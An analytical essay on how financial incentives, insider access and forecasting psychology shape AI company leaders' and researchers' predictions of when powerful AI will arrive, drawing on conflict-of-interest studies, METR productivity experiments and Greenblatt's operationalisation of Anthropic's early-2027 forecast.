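In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. Such warnings are also forecasts about capabilities, since an AI would have to be very powerful to be able to kill everyone by 2030.

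Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. Serazio points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering share offerings that would value them at around a trillion dollars. On this argument, companies worth that much need to sell something extraordinary, and buyers who hear that AI could end civilization will assume it can handle routine tasks such as managing email.

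Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls this "criti-hype". The term comes from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was originally complaining about critics of technology who, as House of Ethics quotes him, "invert boosters' messages", keeping the picture of extraordinary change but focusing on the harm it will do. A critic who takes her picture of AI from a company's announcements is like Goldman's follower of a guru. She seems to confirm the company's claims independently, as an opponent, but has no evidence of her own.

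Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes a more specific charge about "system cards", the documents in which AI companies describe a model's training and failures. The card for GPT-4 contains an alarming story about the model's behaviour but leaves out the prompts and other help that people gave the model. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, and Quanta suggests that frightening stories are the best advertising they could have. This is the most useful form of the charge because anyone can check exactly what the model did and how much people helped.

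Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings protect companies from regulation. He notes that official American and European lists of AI risks from 2016 and 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. In 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, politicians were worried about discrimination and deepfakes. Then the executives began talking about extinction, and within months von der Leyen was pushing to weaken much of the Act. He doubts that the executives planned this together. The timing suggests that the warnings influenced politicians but doesn't prove it, because ChatGPT had appeared a few months before the first warning and could have changed their worries by itself.

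Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls AI companies' warnings "doom trolling" and compares them to Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing while less careful carmakers exist. If the companies believe what they say, he argues, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He leaves out a third possibility, which Jacobin describes while attacking it, that people at these companies may believe someone worse will build the technology if they don't. That belief could be mistaken or self-serving, but someone who holds it can be sincere about the danger and still work there.

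*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) defends the companies' sincerity. It cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or more. Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he worked outside technology. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he stood to lose about $2 million in shares.

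This is strong evidence against a plot, but Serazio and Jacobin make arguments that don't depend on one. Serazio says the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends it, and Jacobin accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* describes how sincere warnings can serve companies' interests. People who fear AI may have reached their conclusions honestly, but companies that stood to gain helped make those people prominent, so the public hears from a selected group.

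However, people now lose more by issuing these warnings. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected Coxon's warning after he resigned. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a campaign in which industry insiders and political groups accused people who warn about AI of misleading the public or entrenching OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston says these arguments have influenced several politicians and the White House. Amodei has also asked for limits on how fast companies like his own may advance.

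The hostility of other companies doesn't show whether the warnings are good for business. Rivals would also attack the warnings if they expected a law that favoured Anthropic, so their hostility fits both Alexander's account and the theory that Anthropic wants rules that only large companies can meet. Anger from the government is better evidence that the warnings are bad for business, because the government can hurt the company that gave them. In 2023 the executives' warnings got them a respectful hearing in Brussels, but in the autumn of 2026 similar warnings were more likely to bring trouble in Washington, so the later warnings deserve somewhat more weight.

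Some critics of the industry think the argument about advertising misses the point. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* accepts that there is plenty of hype but calls dismissing everything as hype "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what AI is already doing to people's jobs and rights.

### What researchers have measured in other fields

Nobody has measured how much needing to raise money shifts a person's AI forecasts. Researchers have measured the effect of similar conflicts of interest on stock analysts and drug companies, where they had thousands of cases.

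In *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) asked whether investors allow for analysts' conflicts of interest. These conflicts arise because banks that help a company sell its shares also employ analysts who tell the public whether to buy them. For the study's working paper, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004) matched 173,950 recommendations on New York-listed shares with trading records from 1993 to 2002. Fewer than 5% of the recommendations were to sell. On a scale from 1 ("strong sell") to 5 ("strong buy"), analysts with no tie to the company averaged 3.76, and those whose bank had one averaged about a quarter of a point higher.

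The researchers assumed that trades below $20,000 came from individuals and trades above $50,000 came from institutions. They checked whether each group bought or sold more than usual after a recommendation. Institutions did not react to "buy" and sold after "hold", as if they had moved every recommendation down a step. They bought only when an analyst without ties said "strong buy". Individuals took the recommendations literally and trusted both kinds of analyst equally. Following the recommendations literally lost money relative to the market, and lost more when the analyst had a tie. Competition did not fix the problem, since analysts with ties exaggerated more about companies that many other analysts also covered.

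Anthropic's private investors include Fidelity, BlackRock funds and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, which look much more like the institutions in this study than the individual investors. They probably discount what founders tell them. If the pattern holds for AI, the people most likely to take a founder's predicted date literally are ordinary shareholders, customers and voters. The size of the bias measured in the study doesn't apply to AGI forecasts. Institutions could learn how far to discount analysts from thousands of recommendations that succeeded or failed within months, and no one has a record like that for AGI. There is also no large group of forecasters who have seen the same unreleased models as the founders but have no stake in them.

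The same economists later separated deliberate exaggeration from sincere optimism in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2009) by comparing each analyst's recommendation with the earnings forecast issued at the same time. A sincere optimist should be too positive in both, whereas an analyst trying to attract small investors can inflate the recommendation and keep the earnings forecast realistic. A reader could similarly compare the date a founder predicts on stage with the assumptions in her company's budget, if the budget became public.

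In medical research, a conflict of interest can affect evidence as well as opinions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). If 50% of independent studies favoured a product, about 67% of sponsored ones would. The cancer-drug figures that Goldman cited imply a slightly higher ratio of about 1.5. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

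Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference. The sponsored studies were no worse on most of them, and were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received the treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. An AI company's announcement might similarly report sound test scores but draw conclusions that go beyond them. The ratio of 1.34 can't be applied to AI forecasts, because a trial tests a product that already exists.

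### Why knowing about the conflict may not help

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that telling people about a conflict of interest can increase the harm it does. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title describes the experiment, in which 147 students played either advisers or guessers. Advisers closely examined jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average, and suggested a value for each. Guessers read the suggestion, saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds, and earned more for guessing accurately. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. In one group, a note in large type told the guesser about the adviser's incentive to push the guess up.

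| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, guesser not told | Adviser gains from high guesses, guesser told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated more when they knew the guesser had been warned. Cain suggests that some advisers wanted to make up for the discount they expected, and that others felt less guilty about misleading someone who knew the risk. Warned guessers moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had risen by $4. They earned less as a result, although the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

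The average guess in the last column is almost exactly right, partly by luck. People tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice offset that error, but their individual guesses became more scattered. Cain ran a second experiment, partly to avoid this problem, with 261 people and the prices of real houses. Advisers with a conflict again exaggerated more when they had to disclose it. Their average suggestion rose from about $236,000 to about $255,000 for houses that had sold for about $190,000.

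Most listeners already know that AI executives own shares, so the conflict of interest is in effect disclosed, even though the executives don't attach warnings to their forecasts. An executive who expects scepticism might exaggerate to overcome it, as the advisers did. Listeners who know about the shares may feel protected but still discount the forecasts too little. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was far too high or far too low. Warning them that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down made no measurable difference to how much it influenced them.

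Unlike public forecasters, the advisers in the coin experiment were anonymous students with a few dollars at stake, and they never had to face the people they had misled. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still do harm, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

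*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews experiments in which disclosure did help. Cain and Banker argue that disclosure works best when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. People listening to AI forecasts have no such clue. Someone who has heard that Amodei was worried about superintelligence in 2013 may reasonably conclude that he is sincere, and forget to ask whether he is too optimistic about the date.

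## What technical insiders know and what can mislead them

An optimist inside an AI company may have good reasons that the public can't see. She can use models before their release and see how her colleagues use them at work. She also knows which experiments failed and what her laboratory plans to try next. Knowing about the failures may be the most valuable, because companies seldom publish them, and outsiders who read only about successes tend to think progress is easier than it is.

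### A head start of a few months

The release of Claude Mythos Preview gives an idea of how far ahead insiders are. Anthropic gave its staff broad access to the model on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. The people training it had seen signs of unusual ability even earlier, which led the company to arrange a safety review before other employees got access. Most customers still couldn't use it in May because of its skill at hacking.

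Most models probably reach the public faster. Segreto (2026) calculates in *The Release Clock* that the average gap between Anthropic's releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in early 2026. A company that releases something every month is unlikely to withhold many finished models for long, although it could release small models often and hold back its best one.

Competitors also catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares the best models that only their makers can run with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Since January 2026, open-weight models have been four months behind on average. If a company releases a model six weeks after its staff start using it, outsiders can typically download a comparable model about five and a half months after the staff started using theirs.

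A reasonable guess from these figures is that insiders are two to four months ahead of the public on finished models, and perhaps six months ahead when a company holds a model back. They may know of research plans a year or more ahead, but a plan is much weaker evidence than a result. Each insider also knows only one company's secrets.

A few months' advance knowledge helps a lot in forecasting next summer but very little in forecasting the 2030s. Suppose an insider knows exactly what will happen over the next four months, and each month's surprises are equally large and unrelated to those of other months. The table shows how much better her forecast would be than an equally skilled outsider's.

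| How far ahead the forecast looks | Share of the uncertainty (variance) she has removed | Reduction in her typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 67% | 42% |
| 1 year | 33% | 18% |
| 2 years | 17% | 9% |
| 5 years | 7% | 3% |
| 10 years | 3% | 2% |

Even for the two to three years Amodei discussed at Davos, the head start would have made him only slightly more accurate.

The calculation understates an insider's advantage if she learns something about the speed of progress. An insider who sees a model four months early knows where AI will be in four months. If she also learns that AI has sped up AI research by 20%, and the speedup lasts, a milestone that was ten years away is now about eight years and four months away. Amodei's remark that progress has been "drastically faster" since the summer of 2026 is a claim of this kind. Inside knowledge about acceleration could therefore matter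 for long forecasts if insiders can judge it accurately.

Insiders' knowledge hasn't led them to agree about timelines. In their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions. (Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) If the laboratories held secret evidence that settled the matter, the people who had seen it should agree more than they do.

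### Building a technology and predicting it

Much of what researchers know about expert forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts in the 1980s. In his 2005 book, he reported that the experts on average did little better than simple rules, such as assuming things would carry on as before. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and famous experts tended to do worse than obscure ones. In later forecasting tournaments, Tetlock identified "superforecasters", who consistently beat most other people although many had no special knowledge of the subject.

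Tetlock's experts predicted wars and elections they could do little about. An engineer who predicts what her own team will finish by March has some control over the outcome and has probably made dozens of similar predictions before. She will soon find out whether she was right, which helps people improve. But she has never had that feedback on a forecast of AGI, and practice at predicting week-long experiments may not help much with a question that takes a decade to settle.

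In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s, and found no sign that experts' dates differed from non-experts'. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were made.

Later work on a corrected version of the same collection did find differences. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives these median dates:

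| Group | Median predicted date |
|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 |
| Researchers working on AGI | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 2101 |

Selection, as in Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about who joins the AI companies, explains this order better than technical knowledge does. Researchers working on AGI gave dates 18 years earlier than other AI researchers, who had much the same training, and close to those of futurists, many of whom had no such training. However, the predictions were made over a period of at least 12 years, so some of the gap may come from when each group made them.

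Surveys of AI researchers suggest that many had no settled forecast to report. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at leading conferences. The median forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. The median forecast for when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation was 2138, 77 years later, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing.

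When the organisers repeated the survey in 2022, researchers were much too pessimistic about some abilities despite their technical training. The survey kept a few milestones that AI had already passed, including playing poker well enough to win the World Series. A program had managed this in 2019 by beating professional champions, but the researchers expected it in 2027. Few of them worked on poker, and a specialist in computer vision may know little more about other branches of AI than an attentive newspaper reader. The researchers also expected five abilities to take four to ten years, but ChatGPT had all five within about three months.

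Academic researchers also seem to have learned from the same events as everyone else. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a 2019 survey put the median date for human-level AI at 2060, not significantly different from the 2016 result. Sarma and colleagues note that the median then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between those two. If the researchers had anticipated it, their dates should have started to move before the public's did.

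A technical audience can also be far too confident. Carlini (2025), an AI security researcher, asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For each, they gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, their ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them. Carlini found the same overconfidence both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought language models would never be useful.

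### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, has measured how well skilled people judge whether AI speeds up their work. For Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on large software projects they had helped build for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a reported bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on each job. The programmers finished 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and recorded how long they took.

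The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result. The table converts all the answers into the time needed for a job that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Prediction by 34 economists | 61 |
| Prediction by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Programmers' own prediction | 76 |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

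AI made the programmers slower, but after months of using it they still believed that it had made them faster. They misjudged this effect even though they could tell long jobs from short ones. Their predictions of how long each job would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI.

Screen recordings show that, with AI allowed, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort. They may have mistaken ease for speed, but the researchers found no clear evidence for or against this.

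The slowdown itself applies to few people today. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower. The programmers knew their projects so well that an assistant could add unusually little. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which much stronger models have long since replaced.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 jobs. METR (2026) reported in February that ten programmers from the first experiment now took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back jobs that they didn't want to do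 without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some from taking part.

The programmers could pick out the jobs where AI would help more, even if they expected too much from it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's reanalysis of the second experiment, estimates that AI cut the time jobs took by 6% overall, but by 12% on jobs where the programmers had expected it to save a lot.

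By 2026, people who said AI made them faster were probably right, but they could still be wrong about how much faster. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, about their gains from AI. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. The gap makes sense if AI leads people to do things that were not worth doing before. METR gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive display of her data much faster than she once could have, although her project doesn't really need it.

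Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The first experiment was finding a slowdown at that time, although its participants were different people doing different work. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first experiment. That knowledge could have made their answers more accurate or just more cautious, and METR leans weakly towards more accurate.

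Reviews of other studies reached similar conclusions. Wittig (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found that the benefits of AI coding assistants look stronger when researchers ask programmers for their impressions than when researchers use objective measures. *Vibe Coding* (2026) compares the 50% gain that Anthropic's employees reported in 2025 with METR's first result, and attributes the gap of about 70 percentage points entirely to the method of measurement. The method probably accounts for part of the gap, but attributing all of it to the method goes too far, because Anthropic's employees and METR's programmers worked on different projects.

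### From faster work to faster progress

These results bear on insiders' claims that AI is speeding up AI research. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that technical staff thought the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI, but the company estimated that its overall progress had sped up by less than two times. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and writing code faster does not give them more of it.

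Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the fourfold gain its staff reported, or about fortyfold. If progress follows a simple power law in productivity, the exponent is about 0.19, and a fourfold productivity gain makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. If the staff overestimated as much as METR's survey suggests people do, and the true gain was twofold, progress would be only about 1.14 times as fast. At 1.3 times the earlier pace, ten years of progress would take nearly eight years, not the two and a half that an outsider might assume on hearing "four times as productive."

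In the first weeks of internal use, some Anthropic employees also said that Mythos had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic admits that it checked only the favourable claims, so it would not have found contributions that people had overlooked.

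The models of late 2026 are stronger than Mythos Preview, so its figure of 1.3 may already be too low, and Amodei could be right about the summer. A listener still needs to know whether he is describing how busy his staff feel, how much they produce or how fast the models improve. The same question applies to OpenAI's forecast of how much of its research AI will do by March 2028. Sarma and colleagues point out that most evidence about AI's role in AI research comes from researchers at the leading laboratories, who have incentives to emphasise that role, and that the companies own the records that could be used to check this evidence.

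### Pressures towards early dates and late ones

The sums involved can be enormous. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, testified in May 2026 that his stake in the company was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). If investors lost faith in AGI and the company's value fell by a tenth, he would lose nearly $3 billion. Few employees own nearly that much, but shares can still make up most of a researcher's savings. The companies also know that shares motivate people. When OpenAI's founders considered creating a for-profit company in 2017, one attraction was that it could give employees a stake in its success, according to Local News Matters.

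Loyalty and friendship may bias an insider's forecasts as much as owning shares in the company does. A researcher who announces that her company's main approach is failing hurts her colleagues as well as her employer, and she may need their help with her next experiment. She also hears their opinions every day, so if they all expect AGI by 2029, she will feel cautious predicting 2031.

An older survey suggests that researchers' surroundings affect their forecasts. AI Impacts reports an aggregate forecast for human-level AI of 30 years among researchers who had studied in Asia and 74 years among those who had studied in North America. Both groups could read the same published papers. Although the forecasts varied widely, more than half of all respondents guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher. People may assume that the whole field thinks like the colleagues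 they know.

Academics have reasons to favor both early and late dates. An AI professor may find it easier to win grants when AGI seems close, but a distant date may be safer for her reputation, because she won't have to face her colleagues soon if she is wrong. Alexander describes "Platt's law", the half-serious observation that forecasts of advanced AI always put it about 30 years away, which is soon enough to interest an audience and late enough that the forecaster will probably have retired. Academics who can't afford the computing power that the companies use may also prefer to believe that progress will require a new idea.

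Researchers have directly measured few differences between industry and academia, and those differences are mostly not about forecasts. In METR's survey, people at start-ups reported larger gains from AI than others did. A survey covered by Tech Brew (2025) asked whether AI companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, which matters a great deal to those companies. Among people in the AI industry, 25% said yes, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics who study AI sided with the public, and were even more likely to say that companies should need the creator's permission. The difference fits the industry's interests, but it is small and concerns people's preferences rather than their forecasts.

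A better comparison may come from the panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Tetlock and the other researchers behind it ask 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere for monthly forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* covers questions about AGI put to the experts, superforecasters and members of the public, so researchers can compare people who follow AI for a living with people who are good at forecasting.

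Organisations that work on AI safety also have a stake in these forecasts. Donors are more likely to pay for work on a danger five years away than on one fifty years away, and people who gave up other careers to prevent a catastrophe may find it hard to conclude that it wasn't urgent. In the RAND report, a mild example, Sarma and colleagues warn that AGI could arrive within one to four years, and recommend that governments and philanthropists spend more on independent testing by organisations such as METR, Epoch AI and RAND itself. The recommendation may well be right, but RAND would benefit if people followed it.

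METR's first experiment appeared to go against that interest. METR studies the dangers of powerful AI, yet it published evidence that AI was slowing programmers down, which sceptics have quoted ever since. Publishing did not necessarily hurt METR, because a surprising result also brings attention. But METR could have dropped the study or played down the result, and it announced the result prominently instead.

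Sceptics can have as much at stake as optimists. Yann LeCun's doubts about language models suit his start-up, but the start-up can't be what first convinced him, because he set out his alternative in a 2022 paper, before the company existed. However, he was already promoting a rival research programme by then, and the start-up now makes it harder for him to change his mind. Founders who believed in AGI before they raised money to build it are in the same position.

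Even companies that sell AI sometimes benefit from making its progress look slower. Anthropic's safety policy treats AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one as a serious danger. If the company had concluded that Mythos Preview could do this, it would have had to explain how it was keeping the risk low, and regulators would probably have taken an interest. Sarma and colleagues suspect that fear of regulation and bad publicity makes laboratories reluctant to share figures on this kind of speedup. Anthropic's estimate of "below 2×" might disappoint an investor, but it also put the model under the company's own limit, so a reader shouldn't assume that the estimate went purely against the company's interests.

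### What insiders say in private

METR's first experiment suggests that insiders' optimism about AI is often sincere. If insiders exaggerated only to impress the public, they should be more cautious in private. Some of the experiment's 54 machine-learning experts worked at leading AI laboratories. They had no investors to impress, and METR offered most of the forecasters up to $50, and some up to $100, for an accurate prediction. The experts still predicted that AI would cut the programmers' time by 38%, which was further from the truth than the programmers' own prediction. This is only a partial test, and the question was about AI in 2025, not AGI.

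Anthropic employees were more cautious in an internal survey about Mythos Preview. Of 18 respondents, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. The company suspected both numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with its previous model. Two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, Amodei wrote that AI better than Nobel Prize winners was likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two. He and his employees could both be right, but only if AI improves extremely quickly after reaching the level of a junior employee. His forecast depends much more on expecting that rapid improvement than on anything the staff had seen the model do.

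Court cases occasionally reveal what people wrote when they expected no one else to read it. When Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued the company over its change from a non-profit into a business, his lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal. In 2017 Brockman had written, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he wrote this days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. Brockman testified that he had never made Musk any such commitment, according to *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026). OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) accused Musk of cherry-picking from the journal. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

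The journal is good evidence that Brockman thought about his own fortune while making decisions about AGI, but poor evidence that he didn't believe in it. Local News Matters reports that in the autumn of 2017 the founders were also holding "intense" private discussions about how to raise more money to develop AGI. This was five years before ChatGPT, when they had little to sell and few customers to impress. Brockman seems to have wanted both AGI and a billion dollars, and nothing in the quoted entry suggests that he thought either was a fiction.

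The documents are also a selective record, because each side picked exhibits that helped its case. Those listed by The Verge (2026) go back to a June 2015 email exchange in which Altman set out a plan for an AI laboratory to Musk. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity, so Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for evidence of greed and little reason to look for evidence that the leaders privately expected AGI later than they said publicly.

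## Turning a loose claim into one that can be checked

If events can settle a forecast, readers can score it without knowing what Brockman privately believed. Most AI timelines are too loose to score as first stated, so someone has to operationalise them, which means restating them so that an observation by a set date can decide whether they were right. A checkable forecast specifies an ability, a test, a date, a probability and a judge. Ideally it also lists earlier signs that should appear if it is on track. The table restates an invented claim, that AI will soon do accountants' jobs, in this form.

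| Part | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| Ability | AI prepares a small company's annual accounts from its records, without help |
| Test | A random sample of 200 companies; a set of accounts passes if an auditor finds no serious error |
| Date | 31 December 2028 |
| Probability | 70% that at least 190 sets pass |
| Judge | Auditors who don't work for an AI company and don't know whether a person or an AI prepared the accounts |
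| Earlier sign | At least 150 sets pass by the end of 2027 |

Speakers often leave out the probability, and without it a listener can't tell how much a miss should count against the speaker. The earlier sign gives people time to change their plans before 2028. But a precise forecast can leave out part of the original claim. AI could pass this test while accountants stay busy advising clients and arguing with tax inspectors, so the forecast could come true even if the claim about jobs turned out to be wrong.

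Even a carefully worded forecast can require judgment to score. In January 2026 a writer for the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. When AI began proving dozens of obscure theorems, the writer, who was trying to rule against their own forecast, decided it had failed, then looked again and found the matter more ambiguous.

### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

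In a March 2025 blog post about its advice to the White House, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to make this prediction checkable in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which Redwood Research published that November.

He began with the definition. Besides exceeding Nobel Prize winners, powerful AI in Amodei's description can use a computer as a remote employee would, and its makers can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt inferred that such a system could do all or nearly all of the following:

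- AI research and development, with progress at least about as fast as human staff would achieve.
- The scientific research that people could do remotely at most companies and laboratories in most relevant fields.
- The great majority of other office jobs that people can do remotely.

He would call the forecast clearly wrong if AI obviously can't do any of these at the start of July 2027. This deadline is generous, because he thinks "early 2027" more naturally ends in April. Employees of AI companies should find it fairly easy to judge whether AI has automated their own research. Outsiders may have to wait longer if a company doesn't release its best system.

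The probability was harder to determine because Anthropic worded the forecast differently in different places. Greenblatt reads "we expect" as more than 50%. But in the document it sent to the White House, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and he thinks "could" may mean only about 25%. The blog post cited as its source an essay in which Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. Greenblatt settled on 50% as Anthropic's probability and gave his own as about 6%.

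How much a miss should count against Anthropic depends on whether its claim is read as "expect", taken here as a 50% probability, or "could", taken as 25%. If powerful AI has not arrived by July 2027, Greenblatt will have given that outcome a probability of 94%, which is 1.9 times the probability under the "expect" reading but only 1.25 times that under the "could" reading. Neither ratio would discredit a forecaster. If powerful AI does arrive by then, Anthropic will have given that outcome about eight times Greenblatt's probability under the "expect" reading and about four times under the "could" reading.

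Amodei gave another version that month, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners would arrive in "another two years, three years, maybe four", and put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". If that confidence applies to the full four years, the deadline is March 2029. A person could consistently hold this view and still give early 2027 a 50 percent chance or less. Someone who heard only "early 2027" would not know that it was the start of a range that ran two years longer.

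### Signs that should have appeared in 2026

Anthropic had not said what people should see in 2026 if its forecast was right, so Greenblatt worked backwards from March 2027. He used the *AI 2027* scenario by Kokotajlo's group, in which he thought a system as capable as the one Anthropic predicted appears in September 2027. He judged that real AI in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario. For Anthropic to be right, progress that takes 27 months in the scenario would have to happen in 17. He also assumed that progress would be fairly smooth, with no sudden breakthrough.

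The speeds in his schedule below are for research engineers at an AI company. "Twice as fast" means that AI helps the company as much as if its engineers did all their engineering work, including meetings, at double speed.

| Date | What should happen if the forecast is on track |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Engineers are perhaps 1.3 times as fast |
| March 2026 | Engineers are 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day; people write very little code by hand |
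| June 2026 | Engineers are almost 3 times as fast; AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Engineers are about 5 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks of many months and, with some management, can do a junior research engineer's job |
| October or November 2026 | AI usually completes huge projects that are easy to check, such as rewriting the Rust compiler from scratch |
| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering |
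| February 2027 | AI does all or nearly all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt expected real progress to be three to four times slower, so that December 2026 would look roughly like the March row. His main evidence was METR's measurements of time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The trend pointed to a time horizon of 16 hours at a 50% success rate by the end of 2026.

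The March signs appeared roughly on schedule. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives METR's result for Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours. AI therefore reached the level the trend predicted for December at least six months early. Greenblatt halves METR's figures to estimate performance on typical tasks inside an AI company, and half of 16 hours is one working day. Anthropic's staff had the model by March, and even half of the fourfold gain they reported would satisfy the March row. Greenblatt evidently doubts the fourfold figure. In a post listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if it were true.

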